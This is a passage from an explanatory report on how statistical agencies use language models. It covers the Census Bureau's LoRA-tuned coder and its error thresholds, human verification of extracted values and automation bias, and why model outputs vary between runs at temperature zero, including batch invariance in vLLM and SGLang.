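The production coder starts from Meta's Llama. A language model's last layer normally scores every token in its vocabulary, but this version has two output layers, called heads, one for industry codes and one for occupation codes. The usual way to turn such scores into probabilities is pₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ), where zₖ is the score for code k and the sum runs over every code on the list. Both heads use the same representation of the whole response. If someone's employer is a hospital, for instance, a healthcare occupation becomes more likely, and the job title "registered nurse" makes the healthcare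 industry more likely.

The developers trained the model on answers that clerks had coded in 2024. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each table of weights W unchanged and learns a small correction BA, so that the model computes with W + BA. B and A are narrow tables that hold far fewer numbers than W, so training requires fewer computing resources. Before the launch in late 2025, the team trained the model further on selected cases from 2023 and on cases it described as "problematic".

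The coder accepts a code if its probability is at least 0.82, which gives an error rate of about 6%. Clerks now have to meet the same 6% limit.

| | Old coder | New coder |
|---|---|---|
| Industry codes assigned | 54% | 70% |
| Occupation codes assigned | 43% | 68% |
| Cases with both codes assigned | 28% | 52% |
| Probability cut-off | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Time per run | 20 minutes | about 6 hours |

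### Where the saving comes from

A case skips the clerks only if both of its codes pass the cut-off, so the joint rate determines the workload. As that rate rose from 28% to 52%, the share of cases that went to clerks fell from 72% to 48%. The survey produces a little over 2 million cases a year. At 2.1 million, clerks would have handled about 1.51 million before and 1.01 million after, or 500,000 fewer, which is the figure Beckhusen and colleagues give. They put the reduction at 32%, while the rounded rates imply 33%.

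The two coders calculate their probabilities differently, so the lower cut-off does not mean the Census Bureau became less strict. The limit on errors did rise, though, from 5% in 2012 to 6%. The higher limit explains little of the gain for occupation. In the 2010 data, the old coder disagreed with clerks on 8.4% of occupations when it coded half of them, while the new one codes 68% with about 6% wrong. The higher limit may explain more of the gain for industry, since the old coder could have coded 60% of cases with 5.4% disagreement.

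The new coder takes about 18 times as long to run and needs cloud computing, but six hours is not much for a survey that sends cases to its clerks once a month. The team is more concerned about the referral rate, apparently the share of cases that clerks cannot settle and pass to someone else. If it rises, it could offset part of the saving.

The model and the clerks have the same 6% error limit, but the clerks must now meet it on harder cases because the model codes the ones that are easier for it. The model's 6% is also an average. If its probabilities are accurate, a code that only just passes has nearly an 18% chance of being wrong, but the many near-certain codes bring the average down. About 1.1 million cases a year now skip the clerks, and at a 6% error rate roughly 65,000 of them would be coded wrongly. The effect on a published table depends on which codes the errors fall in.

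A model that learns from clerks' work can also learn their mistakes. According to the Census Bureau's *Changes in the Occupation Estimates of Office and Administrative Support Workers* (2025), a planned change in coding procedures put unexpectedly many 2024 answers into a catch-all code for office workers, so the apparent growth in that occupation was probably not real. The Bureau adjusted the procedures, but the problem lasted into the first months of 2025.

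The notice does not mention the new coder, which was not yet in production. But the coder was trained on answers that clerks coded in 2024. If that data contained the inflated code, the model could have learned to overuse it, and those errors would have been counted as correct in a test against the same clerks' codes. The extra training on 2023 cases may have prevented this. The first annual figures the coder could have affected are the Census Bureau's *2025 American Community Survey 1-year Estimates* (2026), released on 29 October.

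### How far the Census result carries

The Census Bureau example supports the broader claim that an agency can put a language model into production by setting a limit on errors and sending doubtful cases to people. An agency that plans to send documents to a chatbot company should be careful about citing it, because the Bureau runs a stored classifier, not a hosted model that writes text. The example also doesn't test Webb's idea of counting disagreements, because only one model assigns the codes.

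The new coder was compared with an older statistical method, not a set of rules. Both had learned from the same kind of examples, and the new coder did better.

Beckhusen and colleagues say that fixed rules or fuzzy matching, which finds near-identical spellings, are a better choice than a language model for coding some text answers, because they cost less to run and are easier to maintain. They also still see value in the old coder and suggest automating updates to its dictionary. Their position is closer to Webb's warning about needless model calls than to the advice to use a model by default.

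The Bureau of Labor Statistics has had good results without a language model. In its Consumer Expenditure Diary Survey, people write down what they buy, and "khakis", "joggers" and "work pants" all need the same code for pants and shorts. According to the agency's *Autocoding open-ended text into item codes in the Consumer Expenditure Diary Survey* (2026), if-then rules code meals outside the home. For other purchases, a program first looks for an exact match in a dictionary, which settles about half of the records. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, predicts codes for the rest, and people review the low-confidence predictions. Coding became more than 70% faster with no increase in the number of wrong codes. The agency did not publish an accuracy rate, so we can't tell whether a language model would have done better.

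Some agencies report only how much work they saved. Wiley of the Census Bureau presented figures for two other classification tools. BEACON cut the number of answers that needed manual classification from 400,000 to 168,000, and SINCT cut it from 1 million to 220,000. Any tool could save this much work by accepting more doubtful codes, as the coder for the 2000 census did, so the savings mean little without an error rate.

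### Accuracy in other trials

A trial in Zambia comes closer to what most people mean by using an LLM. Rossow, Edison and colleagues worked with the country's statistics agency to test GPT-4 Turbo, a text-generating model from OpenAI, and described the test in the June 2025 version of *Transforming Zambia's Labour Force Survey using artificial intelligence*. The model assigned occupation and industry codes to 1,059 responses from the 2023 survey. In an October revision, Rossow and colleagues concluded that language models could substantially improve on the accuracy of the enumerators, the survey staff who normally assign the codes.

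The result suggests that a general-purpose model can beat the people who currently do the job. But the enumerators were fairly easy to beat, since Rossow and colleagues describe the enumerators' coding as slow and error-prone. The result doesn't show that GPT-4 Turbo would beat the Census Bureau's clerks, who specialise in coding and have to meet an error limit. A sample of about 1,000 is also too small to show how the model handles rare occupations, many of which would appear only once or twice, if at all.

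*Between the Embedding and the Prompt* (Kononykhina, Haensch and Kreuter, 2026) compared different ways of using language models to code occupations and found that the way people described their work mattered more than any choice of model or design. Differences between the descriptions accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the results (intraclass correlation 0.76). If someone answers only "manager", no model has enough information to code which kind of manager they are. An agency might therefore gain more by asking a follow-up question, as the ONS tool Survey Assist does, than by buying a better model.

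## The case for having a person check what the model extracts

Knowing a model's error rate doesn't much help someone who needs one particular value to be right. Researchers who write systematic reviews often have this need. They gather the studies on a question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, and extract the same data from each, often to combine the results into one estimate. If there are only eight trials, one misread number can change the conclusion. Many people in this field, known as evidence synthesis, would therefore let a model draft the values but have a named person check each one against the source and take responsibility for it.

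Reviewers checked each other's work long before language models existed. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of health research, requires two people to extract outcome data independently, according to *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026). Teams short of time may have one person extract the data and another verify it. The paper is the plan for a study that will test having a model extract the data and a person verify it. The study has not yet reported results.

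### What the guidance requires

In November 2025, Cochrane and three partner organisations published *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025). The statement allows review authors to use AI if they can demonstrate that it will not compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. Authors remain accountable for the findings and for the decision to use AI, and they should keep it under human oversight. They should also report any AI that makes or suggests judgements, including AI that extracts data. They should give the tool's version and date of use, evidence that it suits the task, its limitations and any steps they took to verify its output. The statement's definition of AI includes rule-based programs, so the same rules apply to a script that extracts values.

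None of this obliges authors to check every value. Cochrane's group for rapid reviews, which are shortened reviews for urgent decisions, is stricter. In *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues (2025) tell authors not to fully automate any step, and make a human reviewer responsible for "verifying all AI outputs". They recognize that people make mistakes too, citing research in which up to half of the data elements that people extracted contained errors. Where only one person has extracted the data, they encourage using AI as the second checker.

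The joint position builds on a more permissive set of recommendations called RAISE (Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis). In their presentation *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, Thomas and Hair distinguish validation, which tests whether a tool works well enough for a particular review, from verification, which checks whether its outputs are correct. They list data extraction under validation, and tasks such as drafting text under verification. A team could read this as permission to test a model on a sample of papers and then rely on it, which comes close to Webb's position. In *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, Flemyng and Lenkewitz describe a review in which a tool that performed acceptably could decide which abstracts to keep, as long as it flagged disagreements and people could audit its decisions. Both presentations acknowledge that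 the field has not agreed on how well a tool must perform.

### A value and its passage

To make checking quick, the model can return each value with the passage it came from. For the second payment to Calder Council, it might return 3000000 and the words "which took the total to £3 million". The checker sees from the passage that £3 million is a running total and corrects the amount to 600000. The checker would have accepted a correct value, and would have rejected the record if the passage described no payment.

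Before a person checks the extraction, a short script can confirm that the quoted words occur in the document. A page number is much weaker evidence. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table of extracted data and asked a language model to check it. The model accepted nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also accepted all 40 cells that the researchers had swapped between rows or columns, and cited page numbers as the source of the data.

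OpenSanctions, which maintains a public database of people and companies under sanctions, uses a language model to extract names and other details from the press releases in which many regulators announce penalties. It has described how it checks these values in routine work, and its *Here's everything that goes wrong when AI does text extraction* gives examples of the model's mistakes. The model dropped "jr" from a name and, in an otherwise correct record, missed the name under which a company did business. It created an entry for an unnamed suspect, although the prompt had told it to leave such people out. In another case it invented a date of birth, a place of birth and a family relationship.

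At OpenSanctions, an analyst reviews every record the model extracts. The analyst sees the source and the extracted data side by side, and edits the data if necessary before accepting it. Some datasets have needed a handful of corrections and others hundreds. OpenSanctions keeps the corrections as examples for testing and improving the extraction. It considers the effort worthwhile because a missing name could let a sanctioned customer pass a bank's checks, and a wrong name could label an innocent person as a risk. But all the published examples are errors that somebody noticed, and OpenSanctions doesn't estimate how many its analysts miss.

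### What the model leaves out

A checker can catch an invented date of birth fairly easily because no passage supports it, but a missing value has no entry on the screen to prompt the checker to look for it. Suppose the model returns only the £2.4 million award and skips the sentence about the £600,000. The checker compares £2.4 million with its passage, finds that they match, and accepts an incomplete record.

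A fixed form helps a checker notice omissions, because a blank cell under "average age" is a reminder to look for the age. It doesn't help when the number of entries is unknown in advance, as with payments in a report or people in a press release. It also doesn't reveal a partial answer, such as an average without its range. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, an average of 13.35% of extractions were incorrect, 5.28% were incomplete and 7.92% were missing, so about half of the faults were omissions.

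A second model may not help catch omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied software that drafts a doctor's notes from a consultation. In three earlier audits of such notes, omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of all errors. Fox and colleagues made pairs of notes that were identical except that one had a fact removed, added or altered, and asked language models to score each note against the transcript. Across eight designs, the models scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one had been removed. Guessing would have produced a rate of about 50%.

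Rewording the prompt made little difference. The models did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Two methods worked this way, but the more sensitive one still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete notes.

It is less clear that people have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other errors, but *For the record*, a review of speech technology in health care, reports from simulation studies that omissions may be especially hard to spot. Either way, a checker can only notice that something is missing by reading the source, and an interface that shows just the quoted passage saves time by letting the checker skip that step. The checker could first list the payments in the report and then look at the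 model's list, but this gives up much of the time saved.

### How well people check a draft

Checkers can also overlook errors that are in front of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount contradictory information. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested 2,784 online workers on a task very close to official data work. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and had to decide whether the statement above each table, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", was correct. The researchers had written the values in these statements themselves, rather than using an AI, so that they could control the errors.

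Workers caught 82% of errors such as two confused digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that could be spotted only by understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. About four in five workers also rejected a correct value in one table that took specialist knowledge to recognise as correct.

Half the workers had to type in the right value whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer values than the others, as people do when an answer creates extra work, but they were no less accurate because they also rejected fewer correct values. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, which is a problem for an agency whose checkers are the enthusiasts who built the system.

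Beck and colleagues had no group that read the tables without a suggested value, so their experiment cannot separate overtrust from the difficulty of the task. The workers were also not specialists, but experts make similar mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Very experienced readers were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Part of each gap may come from good suggestions helping readers, as well as from bad ones misleading them.

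In another simulation, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 AI drafts of replies to patients, four of which contained errors (described in the PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates. Review can still remove many errors. *For the record* reports that review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

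Checkers can trust work too much even when a person did it. In Sweden's 1965 census, checkers saw the code that a clerk had chosen and either approved or changed it. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, describes a later study in which three skilled coders independently recoded samples of this work. In one sample, the checkers had removed 10 of 19 errors (53%) in an easy variable, each person's relationship to the head of the household, and 27 of 80 (34%) in the much harder variable of industry. Some of those errors were debatable, so these figures probably understate how well the checkers did.

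If a fraction e of the draft values is wrong and checkers correct a fraction c of those errors, a fraction e(1 − c) of the values remains wrong, ignoring errors that the checkers introduce. Lyberg used this arithmetic to question the practice of having the best coders do the checking. Suppose good coders get 10% of cases wrong, weaker coders get 20% wrong, and each group catches half of the other's errors. The final error rate is then 10% if the weaker coders go first and 5% if the good coders do. By the same reasoning, an agency may gain more from a better model than from better checkers.

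By 1986 Statistics Sweden had largely switched to independent verification, in which a second person codes the case without seeing the first code and someone settles the differences. This finds more errors, but it costs more and takes longer. In one series of tests, the majority code was still wrong in 0.7% to 1.8% of cases. An agency could do the same with a model by having a person extract the value before comparing it with the model's. Gartlehner and colleagues suggest a similar approach, with AI as a second checker, but the person then does all the original work, so the benefit is accuracy rather than speed.

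### Too many values to check

Checking every value is practical for a systematic review. The study that will compare a model with human extractors covers 100 trials with 70 data elements each, and at one minute per value a person could check all 7,000 in about 117 hours. At the same speed, a survey with 2 million records would take about 33,000 hours even with only one value per record, or roughly 20 people working full time for a year. One minute is realistic, since the workers in the emissions experiment averaged 48 seconds per table after the first three.

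*Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice* points out that a full second review would use up the time the model saves. It proposes that people check the results that matter most, such as the main outcomes of influential trials, and a sample of borderline studies. A statistical office could likewise check every very large payment, because a misplaced digit would distort the total.

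The more common compromise is to send people only the doubtful cases. Statistics Sweden was already doing this in 1978, when a computer coded the purchases in a household expenditure survey and clerks handled those it rejected. The saving depends on whether the errors are concentrated among the cases the system marks as doubtful. In an invented example, a model extracts 2 million values, 5% of them wrongly, and checkers correct half of the errors they see.

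| Values that people check | Hours | Wrong values left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100,000 |
| A random fifth | 6,700 | 90,000 |
| The least confident fifth, which contains 80% of the errors | 6,700 | 60,000 |
| All | 33,300 | 50,000 |

If the confidence score helps predict errors, the agency can use it to choose which cases to check and get most of the benefit of full checking for a fifth of the work, but a score unrelated to the errors is no better than choosing cases at random.

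A classifier such as the Census Bureau's gives each code a probability, but a useful score is harder to get from a model that writes free text. The agency can ask the model how confident it is, but the two models in Webb's survey project sometimes disagreed when both reported high confidence. Webb suggests sending people the cases on which two models disagree, but this still misses any error that both make. Fox and colleagues found that asking a model to find faults in the draft works poorly for omissions. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* reports no known evidence on whether a model can reliably detect and correct its own extraction errors, and describes a plan to test this with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

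An agency can test its model's confidence scores by having people extract the values for a random sample of the accepted cases without seeing the model's answers. If the model is wrong about as often in these cases as in those it marked as doubtful, the threshold reduces the checkers' work but doesn't direct them to the errors.

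## Can the same run give the same data twice?

When an agency measures a model's errors on a sample, or has people check the model's drafts, it is looking at the output of one run. If it sends the same documents to the same model again, some values may differ. Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness, but some variation remains because of the way computers add numbers.

### Why the order of addition matters

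Computers store most fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, illustrates the resulting loss of precision with an imaginary computer that keeps three digits. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, but this computer stores it as 1250.

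When a computer rounds after every step, the order of the steps can change the result. Suppose a computer rounds every result to three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1230 + 4, it gets 1234 and stores 1230, and adding the second 4 leaves it at 1230. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1238 and stores 1240.

Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. In the programming language Python, (0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20 equals 0 because 0.1 is lost when added to a number with 21 digits, while 0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20) equals 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, shuffled them 10,000 times, added them up after each shuffle, and got 102 different sums, all extremely close to zero.

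A language model computes its score for each possible next token through a long chain of such sums, many with thousands of terms. Scripts that do arithmetic with fractions can be affected too, as the photoluminescence tool was.

### From a rounding difference to a different answer

Usually one token scores so far above the rest that a tiny change in its score makes no difference, but when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change can alter which one the model writes. As an invented example, suppose a model is reading the sentence about Calder Council's second payment, of £600,000, which took the total to £3 million. It has written the field name `amount_gbp` and is about to write the first digit. The digit 6 scores 17.502 and the digit 3 scores 17.501, so at temperature zero the model writes 6. If a different order of addition lowers the score for 6 by 0.002, the model writes 3. Each new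 token depends on those before it, so one run goes on to write 600000 and the other 3000000.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the next token, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The 1,000 runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. Most of these texts must have split later, since only eight answers continued with "New York City".

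Messina and Scotta call the randomness that remains at temperature zero "background temperature" (*Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, 2026).

### Why other people's requests affect the result

Language models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which divide their work among many cores. The cores finish in an unpredictable order, but the software that runs language models rarely lets this change the order in which their results are added. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two tables of numbers on a GPU 1,000 times, the results were identical. The lab found that the order in which cores finish, a common explanation for the variation, isn't the main cause.

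The order does depend on how many requests the server is handling. To save time, a server processes several requests together as a batch. In a large batch, each core can take one request's sum and add it up from beginning to end. In a small batch, some cores would have nothing to do, so the software may split each sum into parts, give the parts to different cores and then add the partial sums. This is faster, but the rounding is different. In one test, Thinking Machines Lab multiplied a single row of numbers by a table, first alone and then together with 2,047 other rows. The results for that row differed by up to 1,669. (Each was a sum of 4,096 products, which could be as large as a million.)

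If the server received the same set of requests again, it would give the same answers. But a user of a hosted model can't see or control what other people send, so the answers appear to vary at random. An agency with its own server can have the same problem if its documents are batched differently on different days.

A classifier such as the Census Bureau's coder relies on the same kind of sums. It writes no text that could diverge, but a case whose probability is almost exactly at the cut-off could go to a clerk in one run but not the next.

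### Fixing the order of addition

A model is batch-invariant if the result for one request does not depend on which other requests the server processes with it. To achieve this, programmers have to fix the order of addition in three operations:

- RMSNorm rescales a list of numbers by its typical size, which requires adding up their squares. The simplest fix is to have one core do each sum from beginning to end, even when this leaves other cores idle.
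- Matrix multiplication combines the numbers with the model's weights. Software normally switches between several methods depending on the batch size. The fix is to use one method for every size, which made this operation about 20% slower in Thinking Machines Lab's tests.
- Attention combines information from the earlier tokens in a text, and is the hardest to fix. With 1,000 earlier tokens, the software might normally create four parts of 250 to keep the cores busy, and a different number of parts under a different load. The fix is to set the size of the parts. With a size of 256, there are always three parts of 256 and one of 232.

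With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The main drawback was speed. In a separate test on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the normal software and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. An improved attention program reduced this to 42 seconds, still 62% longer than normal.

Other developers soon reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% with the two fastest versions of the attention program, also on Qwen3-8B but with much longer texts. At that rate, a six-hour job would take about eight hours. The extra time would matter a lot to a company answering millions of chat messages, but probably not to an agency that codes its survey answers once a month.

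### What is available in late 2026

An agency that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can now turn on batch invariance in two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. Both leave it off by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as beta and lists the models on which it has passed tests, including some from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families. vLLM's version supports recent chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel. Earlier, it supported only newer NVIDIA chips.

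SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar mode that also works at temperatures above zero. The user supplies a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, and the same seed always gives the same answer. An agency could therefore ask for ten different answers to the same question and still reproduce all ten.

These features are worth testing before an agency relies on them. Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, tried the first version of vLLM's fix on small models and found that none was batch-invariant on their machines. They did not test the model that vLLM's developers used, and vLLM has since changed the feature. Even a working fix makes results match only within one setup. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different GPU or software version may give a different result, although it should give that result every time.

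Users of hosted models have less control. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* says users can send a seed and compare a "system fingerprint", a code that identifies the server's configuration. If the seed, settings and fingerprint match, the outputs will "mostly be identical". Microsoft's *Reproducible output*, which covers OpenAI models on Microsoft's servers, warns that matching seeds and fingerprints do not guarantee the same answer, and that longer answers generally vary more. OpenAI may be phasing out the seed. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that OpenAI has marked the seed as deprecated in one interface and does not offer it in another.

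Some hosted models no longer let users set the temperature to zero. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, a request that sets the temperature can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, which the company released in October 2026 for high-volume work. Anthropic had already made Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 reject any temperature other than the default. According to the programming site Real Python, the only accepted value is 1.0, at which the model still chooses tokens at random. An agency whose procedures require a temperature of zero can't follow them on these models.

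Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026), in *Randomness In Large Language Models*, conclude that exact reproduction is generally not possible with a company's hosted model. Besides random sampling and rounding, the causes they list are unannounced changes to the model and expert routing, in which a model sends each token through only some of its internal networks. They say that running an open-weight model locally gives more control, but that the result still depends on all of the hardware and software.

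### How much the output varies

In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) report the most detailed measurements by model and task. They tested five models on three kinds of financial work: answering questions from the annual reports of three large banks, writing client summaries in a fixed format, and turning questions into SQL database queries. They ran each combination of model, task and temperature 16 times, for 480 runs in total, and counted two outputs as identical only if every character matched.

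At temperature zero, the two smallest models, Qwen2.5-7B and Granite-3-8B, gave identical outputs every time on all three tasks. Qwen's outputs stayed identical even when it received 16 requests at once. The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave identical outputs in 12.5% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5% to 36%. On questions about the annual reports, two mid-sized models were in between, at 75% and 56%.

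Consistency also depended on the task. At a temperature of 0.2, the SQL queries remained stable, but the answers about annual reports were identical in only 25% to 75% of runs. SQL's strict syntax leaves a model fewer ways to write a query than to phrase an answer.

Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that larger models are less consistent and that GPT-OSS-120B is unsuitable for regulated financial work in any configuration. Their data don't show that size is the cause. Five models are too few to separate size from differences in design and in the servers that ran them. LMSYS found that a small model can vary too. When it sent prompts to Qwen3-8B in changing batches with the normal software, 50 trials produced between one and 18 different outputs, depending on the prompt and the attention program. With batch invariance turned on, every test produced only one. vLLM now lists GPT-OSS-120B among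 the models that have passed its own tests, so a large model can also be consistent on suitable software. (Both researchers work at IBM, which makes Granite.)

| Model | Test | Result with normal software |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 1,000 long answers, temperature zero | 80 different texts |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 trials per prompt in changing batches | 1 to 18 different texts |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Granite-3-8B | 16 runs per financial task, temperature zero | 100% identical |
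| GPT-OSS-120B | 16 runs per condition, temperature zero | 12.5% identical |

Accuracy can vary along with the text. Khatchadourian and Franco cite work by Baldwin and colleagues in which accuracy differed by up to 15% between runs at temperature zero.

### Different words, same value

The figures in the table count any difference in the text, so they overstate how often an extracted value changes. Khatchadourian and Franco measure the difference between two texts by normalised edit distance, d = ED / L, where ED is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into the other and L is the length of the longer text. The distance is 7/12, or 0.58, between "£2.4 million" and "£2.4m", which are the same amount, but 1/5, or 0.2, between "£2.4m" and "£2.6m", which differ by £200,000.

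They therefore define a separate measure, factual drift, which counts two answers as different if they cite different sources or contain numbers that differ by more than 5%. This measure is closer to what an agency needs, but the tolerance is too loose for public records, since £2.4 million and £2.5 million would count as the same amount. An agency that publishes individual payments would need to compare the exact amounts.

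Converting values to a standard form before comparing them removes many differences in wording, but the agency has to decide which values count as the same. Feynman was born in Queens, which is part of New York City, so both versions of that sentence were right. The two answers would agree if the agency wanted the city, but the second would be incomplete if it wanted the borough.

Extraction should vary less between runs than essay writing because its output is shorter. As a rough illustration, suppose each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming out differently in a second run. The chance that at least one of n tokens differs is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which is about 0.2% for a 20-token record and 9.5% for a 1,000-token essay.

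Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and a difference anywhere in it can change the result. Anthropic doesn't let users turn this reasoning off on Claude Opus 5.5, for example. A 20-token record may therefore depend on thousands of tokens that the agency never sees.

### Totals and single records

People disagree about how much of this variation an agency should accept. Khatchadourian and Franco argue that regulated finance requires reproducible output, and that a model with 95% accuracy would still fail this requirement if a quarter of its output varied between runs. Their example is a bank that must show its regulator that customers with identical profiles receive identical credit decisions. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the view that a little more randomness is harmless in a system that already relies on probabilities, because the added randomness can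 hide real bugs.

Coqueret and colleagues instead want researchers to treat each output as a draw from a distribution and report how the outputs vary. Statisticians already treat survey estimates this way, since an estimate would have been slightly different if the statistical office had interviewed other people.

*Drift Inspector* (Karimov, Ostarkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that relies on stable totals to track what researchers contribute to EMNLP, a yearly conference on language technology. A Qwen model extracts each paper's contributions from its abstract as short claims, and other software groups the claims by topic. The main analysis covers 16,576 claims from 4,488 papers published between 2020 and 2025. For each topic and year, the system calculates P, the share of that year's papers with at least one claim on the topic.

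Karimov and colleagues state that re-running the extraction "reproduces aggregate rates but not individual claim strings". The formula helps explain why, since a paper counts once under translation whether the model writes one long claim about its translation method or two short ones. The claims could easily vary between runs because the temperature was 0.2 and 82% of the tokens the team paid for were hidden reasoning.

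The study gives no figures for how closely the rates matched in a repeat run. It does report a tougher test, which replaced the Qwen model with GPT-OSS-120B. The new model found 4.6 claims per paper where the old one found 3.7, but all 15 main trends still pointed in the same direction. Matching the direction is easy when the changes are large, such as the fall from 5.1% to 0.1% in the share of papers with a contribution on parsing (working out the grammar of a sentence). A statistical office also has to get the level right, often to one decimal place.

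A total can stay nearly the same between runs even when many of the records behind it change. Suppose an office codes 100,000 job descriptions, and 2,000 of them are near-ties that are equally likely to be coded "office clerk" or "secretary" in each run. The number of clerks then varies with a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 22. If there are about 10,000 clerks, that is 0.2% of the total, too small to show after rounding in most tables. But two runs would give different codes to about 1,000 job descriptions.

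This works only if the changes are independent and no single record counts for much. If a server update made the model classify all 2,000 near-ties as "office clerk", the total would rise by 1,000, or 10%. A single record can change a total of payments more than a count of people, since one switch from £600,000 to £3 million adds £2.4 million. Figures for small groups can also change more in percentage terms. If a town has 20 clerks and four other people who are near-ties, its count could be anything from 20 to 24.

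A stable total doesn't help the person whose record changes. If an agency used the code to decide who qualified for a training grant, an applicant could be eligible or ineligible depending on how busy the server was that day. Clerks can also disagree about such cases, as Insee's experts did. But an agency can ask a clerk to explain a decision, while an applicant rejected because of a rounding difference would have no reasoning to challenge.

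### When the model repeats an error

Batch invariance would give that applicant the same answer every day, but the answer could still be wrong. If the fixed order of addition gives 3 a higher score than 6, the model will record Calder Council's second payment as £3 million every time. As with the ONS price index, a rerun would not expose the error.

Repeated answers from the same model can be misleading even when they vary a little, because they tend to share its mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) examines how much uncertainty researchers conceal when they combine repeated judgments. By a standard formula, m judgments with pairwise correlation ρ carry as much information as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten runs with a correlation of 0.8 are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent judgments. The paper also warns against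 using a model without checking it on labelled data, which researchers need even to estimate the size of the problem.

Some variation between runs can also be useful. If a model gives different amounts in different runs, those amounts probably had nearly equal probabilities, and a person should look at the source. A batch-invariant model at temperature zero gives the same answer every time, so it doesn't provide this warning. An agency can still get the warning by recording the probability of each token, where the software provides it, or by using several seeds in SGLang. Neither method would catch an error to which the model assigns a high probability.

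### Small changes to the prompt

Batch invariance also does not reduce the variation caused by changing the prompt. In *Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models*, da Silveira, Olivera and colleagues warn that minor changes to the input can cause major changes in the output. Their warning is general, but there is good reason to expect prompts to matter more than re-runs. Rounding changes the scores only slightly, so it mostly affects near-ties. Rewording the prompt changes the calculation's inputs and can reverse a choice that was not close.

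A prompt can also change without anyone editing it. Many pipelines search a set of documents and insert the most relevant passages into the prompt. If two passages are equally relevant, the search may return them in a different order next time, so the model receives a different prompt. Khatchadourian and Franco found that setting the temperature to zero had not been enough to make earlier runs repeatable, partly for this reason. They fixed the order with ordinary code that sorts the passages by relevance, then by the section of the report they come from, and then by identification numbers to break any remaining ties.

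Which candidate codes a model is given can matter more than their order. When Insee changed how it selected them, one model's accuracy fell by ten percentage points. This was a larger change than a new wording, and it affected far more records than the near-ties in the example of the 100,000 job descriptions.

An agency that rewrites a prompt has changed its method, much as if it had given its clerks a new coding manual. It can run the old and new prompts on the same validation sample and compare both sets of results with the experts' codes. It should also run the old prompt twice to see how much the results differ when the prompt stays the same.

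## Can the model be kept the same for years?

When an agency rewrites a prompt, it knows its method has changed and can compare the results. The company behind a hosted model can also change the method by updating the model, and the agency may not notice until its figures change. This is a bigger problem for statistics than for most uses of AI, because people use a series on occupations or public spending to compare this year with earlier ones.

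### Names that move to new models

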